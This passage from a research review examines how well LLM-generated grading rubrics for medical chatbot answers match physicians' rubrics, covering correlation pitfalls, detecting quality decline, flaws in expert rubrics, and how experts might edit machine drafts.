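
### Why correlation hid the asymmetry

Skalnes and colleagues also applied four conventional measures to the same rubrics, including how closely the criteria matched in meaning and how well the scores correlated. All results fell between 0.3 and 0.75, with few significant differences between the three generators. From these measures alone, a reader would have concluded that all three wrote moderately good rubrics.

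Correlation describes only the answers in the sample. For example, three answers might score 30%, 50% and 60% on a physician's rubric and 40%, 70% and 90% on a generated one. The order is the same on both rubrics, so the rank correlation is 1. If a developer then improved the best answer until it scored 100% on the generated rubric, its score on the physician's rubric might stay at 60%. The developer could not have predicted this from the original answers, because they differed mainly in the basic points that both rubrics contain.

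GenRubric reports a similar result. When Chen and colleagues compared only the three answers to each question that scored highest on the experts' rubrics, the correlation for the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 0.457 to 0.179. Correlations tend to fall when answers are closer in quality, but developers of leading models have to choose between answers that are this close.

A different problem with measures of similar meaning is that their results depend on what counts as a match. In Skalnes and colleagues' data, the result was about 0.5 with one set of instructions to the matching model, and about 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other.

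### Detecting decline and guiding improvement

Generated rubrics therefore look more useful for detecting large drops in quality than as a score to optimize. A hospital that changes its chatbot's instructions could use them to check whether the answers have become much worse, but a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean that physicians would see an improvement.

Even as an alarm for declining answer quality, generated rubrics have passed only an easy test. The edited answers had failed a whole rubric, whereas a real decline may be one wrong dose in an otherwise good answer. Physicians' rubrics missed most of the single errors that Farrow and colleagues planted, and nothing in this study suggests that generated rubrics would catch them.

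Which model wrote the best rubrics also depended on their purpose. Opus 5's rubrics were significantly better than Qwen's as a target for improving answers. DeepSeek's were the best at detecting when an answer had become worse on the physicians' rubric. Such answers lost about 10 points more on DeepSeek's rubrics than on the other two models' rubrics.

The small gains seem to conflict with the training results, since training on Rubricon's generated rubrics raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on physicians' rubrics by a fifth. The models' starting points could explain the difference. Qwen3.5-9B is small, and its answers probably lacked some basics that it could learn from training on any sensible rubric. Terra's answers already had most of them. Training also changes a model's habits across many questions, while Terra made the smallest edits it could to one answer. If the starting points do explain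 the difference, generated rubrics will help less as models improve.

### How good a reference is the physician's rubric?

The results suggest that the physicians' rubric and the generated rubrics are both partial selections from a much longer set of useful extras. Answers edited to pass the physicians' rubric also gained little on the generated ones, so the 11% doesn't by itself show that the generated rubrics failed. If the physicians' rubric were a complete account of a good answer, passing all of it should have helped on any reasonable rubric.

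The physicians' rubrics were also the most repetitive of the four. Editing an answer to fail a criterion it had passed changed the verdict on at least one other criterion in the same rubric 53% of the time, and editing it to pass a criterion it had failed did so 29% of the time. Some of this repetition is deliberate. In HealthBench's haemophilia rubric, for example, the two criteria about calling for help mean nearly the same thing once a model has reworded the penalty as a reward.

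The labour rubric in Dhole's paper is very repetitive. Four of its nine positive criteria, worth 37 of 75 points, reward some version of getting the woman to a better-equipped hospital. Two criteria also seem to contradict each other. One gives 7 points for saying that "light pressure" may help a prolonged labour, and the other takes off 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

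Skalnes and colleagues found that physicians' rubrics scored physicians' answers above deliberately bad ones only about 60% of the time. This low figure is due more to the answers than to the rubrics. Following a method of Dhole's, a model had written the bad answers to satisfy a rubric for an unrelated question, and they still met 41% of the criteria in the correct rubric. The physicians' answers also score poorly on physicians' rubrics, so Tkachenko and colleagues treated them as examples rather than ideal answers.

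Expert rubrics in other fields have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry questions from ProfBench, a test of professional knowledge, because some criteria were vague and others were inconsistent about numerical precision.

None of this shows that generated rubrics are as good as physicians'. A physician's criterion that is missing from a generated rubric may be a personal preference or a warning that only a specialist would think of, and Skalnes and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish between the two. A useful control would be to edit answers to pass one physician's rubric and grade them on a second physician's. If the gain were also about 11%, the generated rubrics would be doing as well as another physician's rubric. Shah and colleagues' clinical cases would suit this test because each has rubrics from two clinicians.

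### Experts editing machine drafts

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics. They expect this to bring "enormous time-savings" over writing from scratch, but they give no measurements. The savings are plausible, because a physician can reject a bad criterion in seconds and doesn't have to type out the basic points already in the draft. In FinAutoRubric, experts save even more time by screening reusable criteria once instead of reviewing every rubric.

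The time a physician saves by starting from a draft depends heavily on the draft's length. After one round of refinement, Rubricon's rubrics average about 27 criteria, compared with about 11 in HealthBench. If a physician spends 30 seconds on each criterion, reading the draft takes 13.5 minutes before any corrections or additions. Shah and colleagues' clinicians reported taking a median of 18 minutes per case to write their much shorter rubrics by hand. A draft of 11 criteria would take 5.5 minutes to read, so a system meant to help physicians should probably offer fewer criteria than one that works alone.

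Editing a model's draft may also change which criteria the expert thinks of. *ResearchRubrics* banned model drafts because people tend to stay close to them. If Skalnes and colleagues are right, a draft is most reliable on the basics and least reliable on the finer points that separate good answers from better ones. Physicians should then spend most of their time adding criteria, which is harder with a long, sensible list already in front of them. Before opening the draft, they could write down the two or three most dangerous mistakes they expect, then merge that list with the draft.

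To measure fairly how much time machine-written drafts save, the same physicians could write half of the rubrics from scratch and edit drafts for the other half, with the questions assigned at random. The measured time should include reading the question and fixing criteria that a colleague rejects. Grading answers with planted errors could then show whether the edited rubrics catch as many mistakes as the ones written from scratch.
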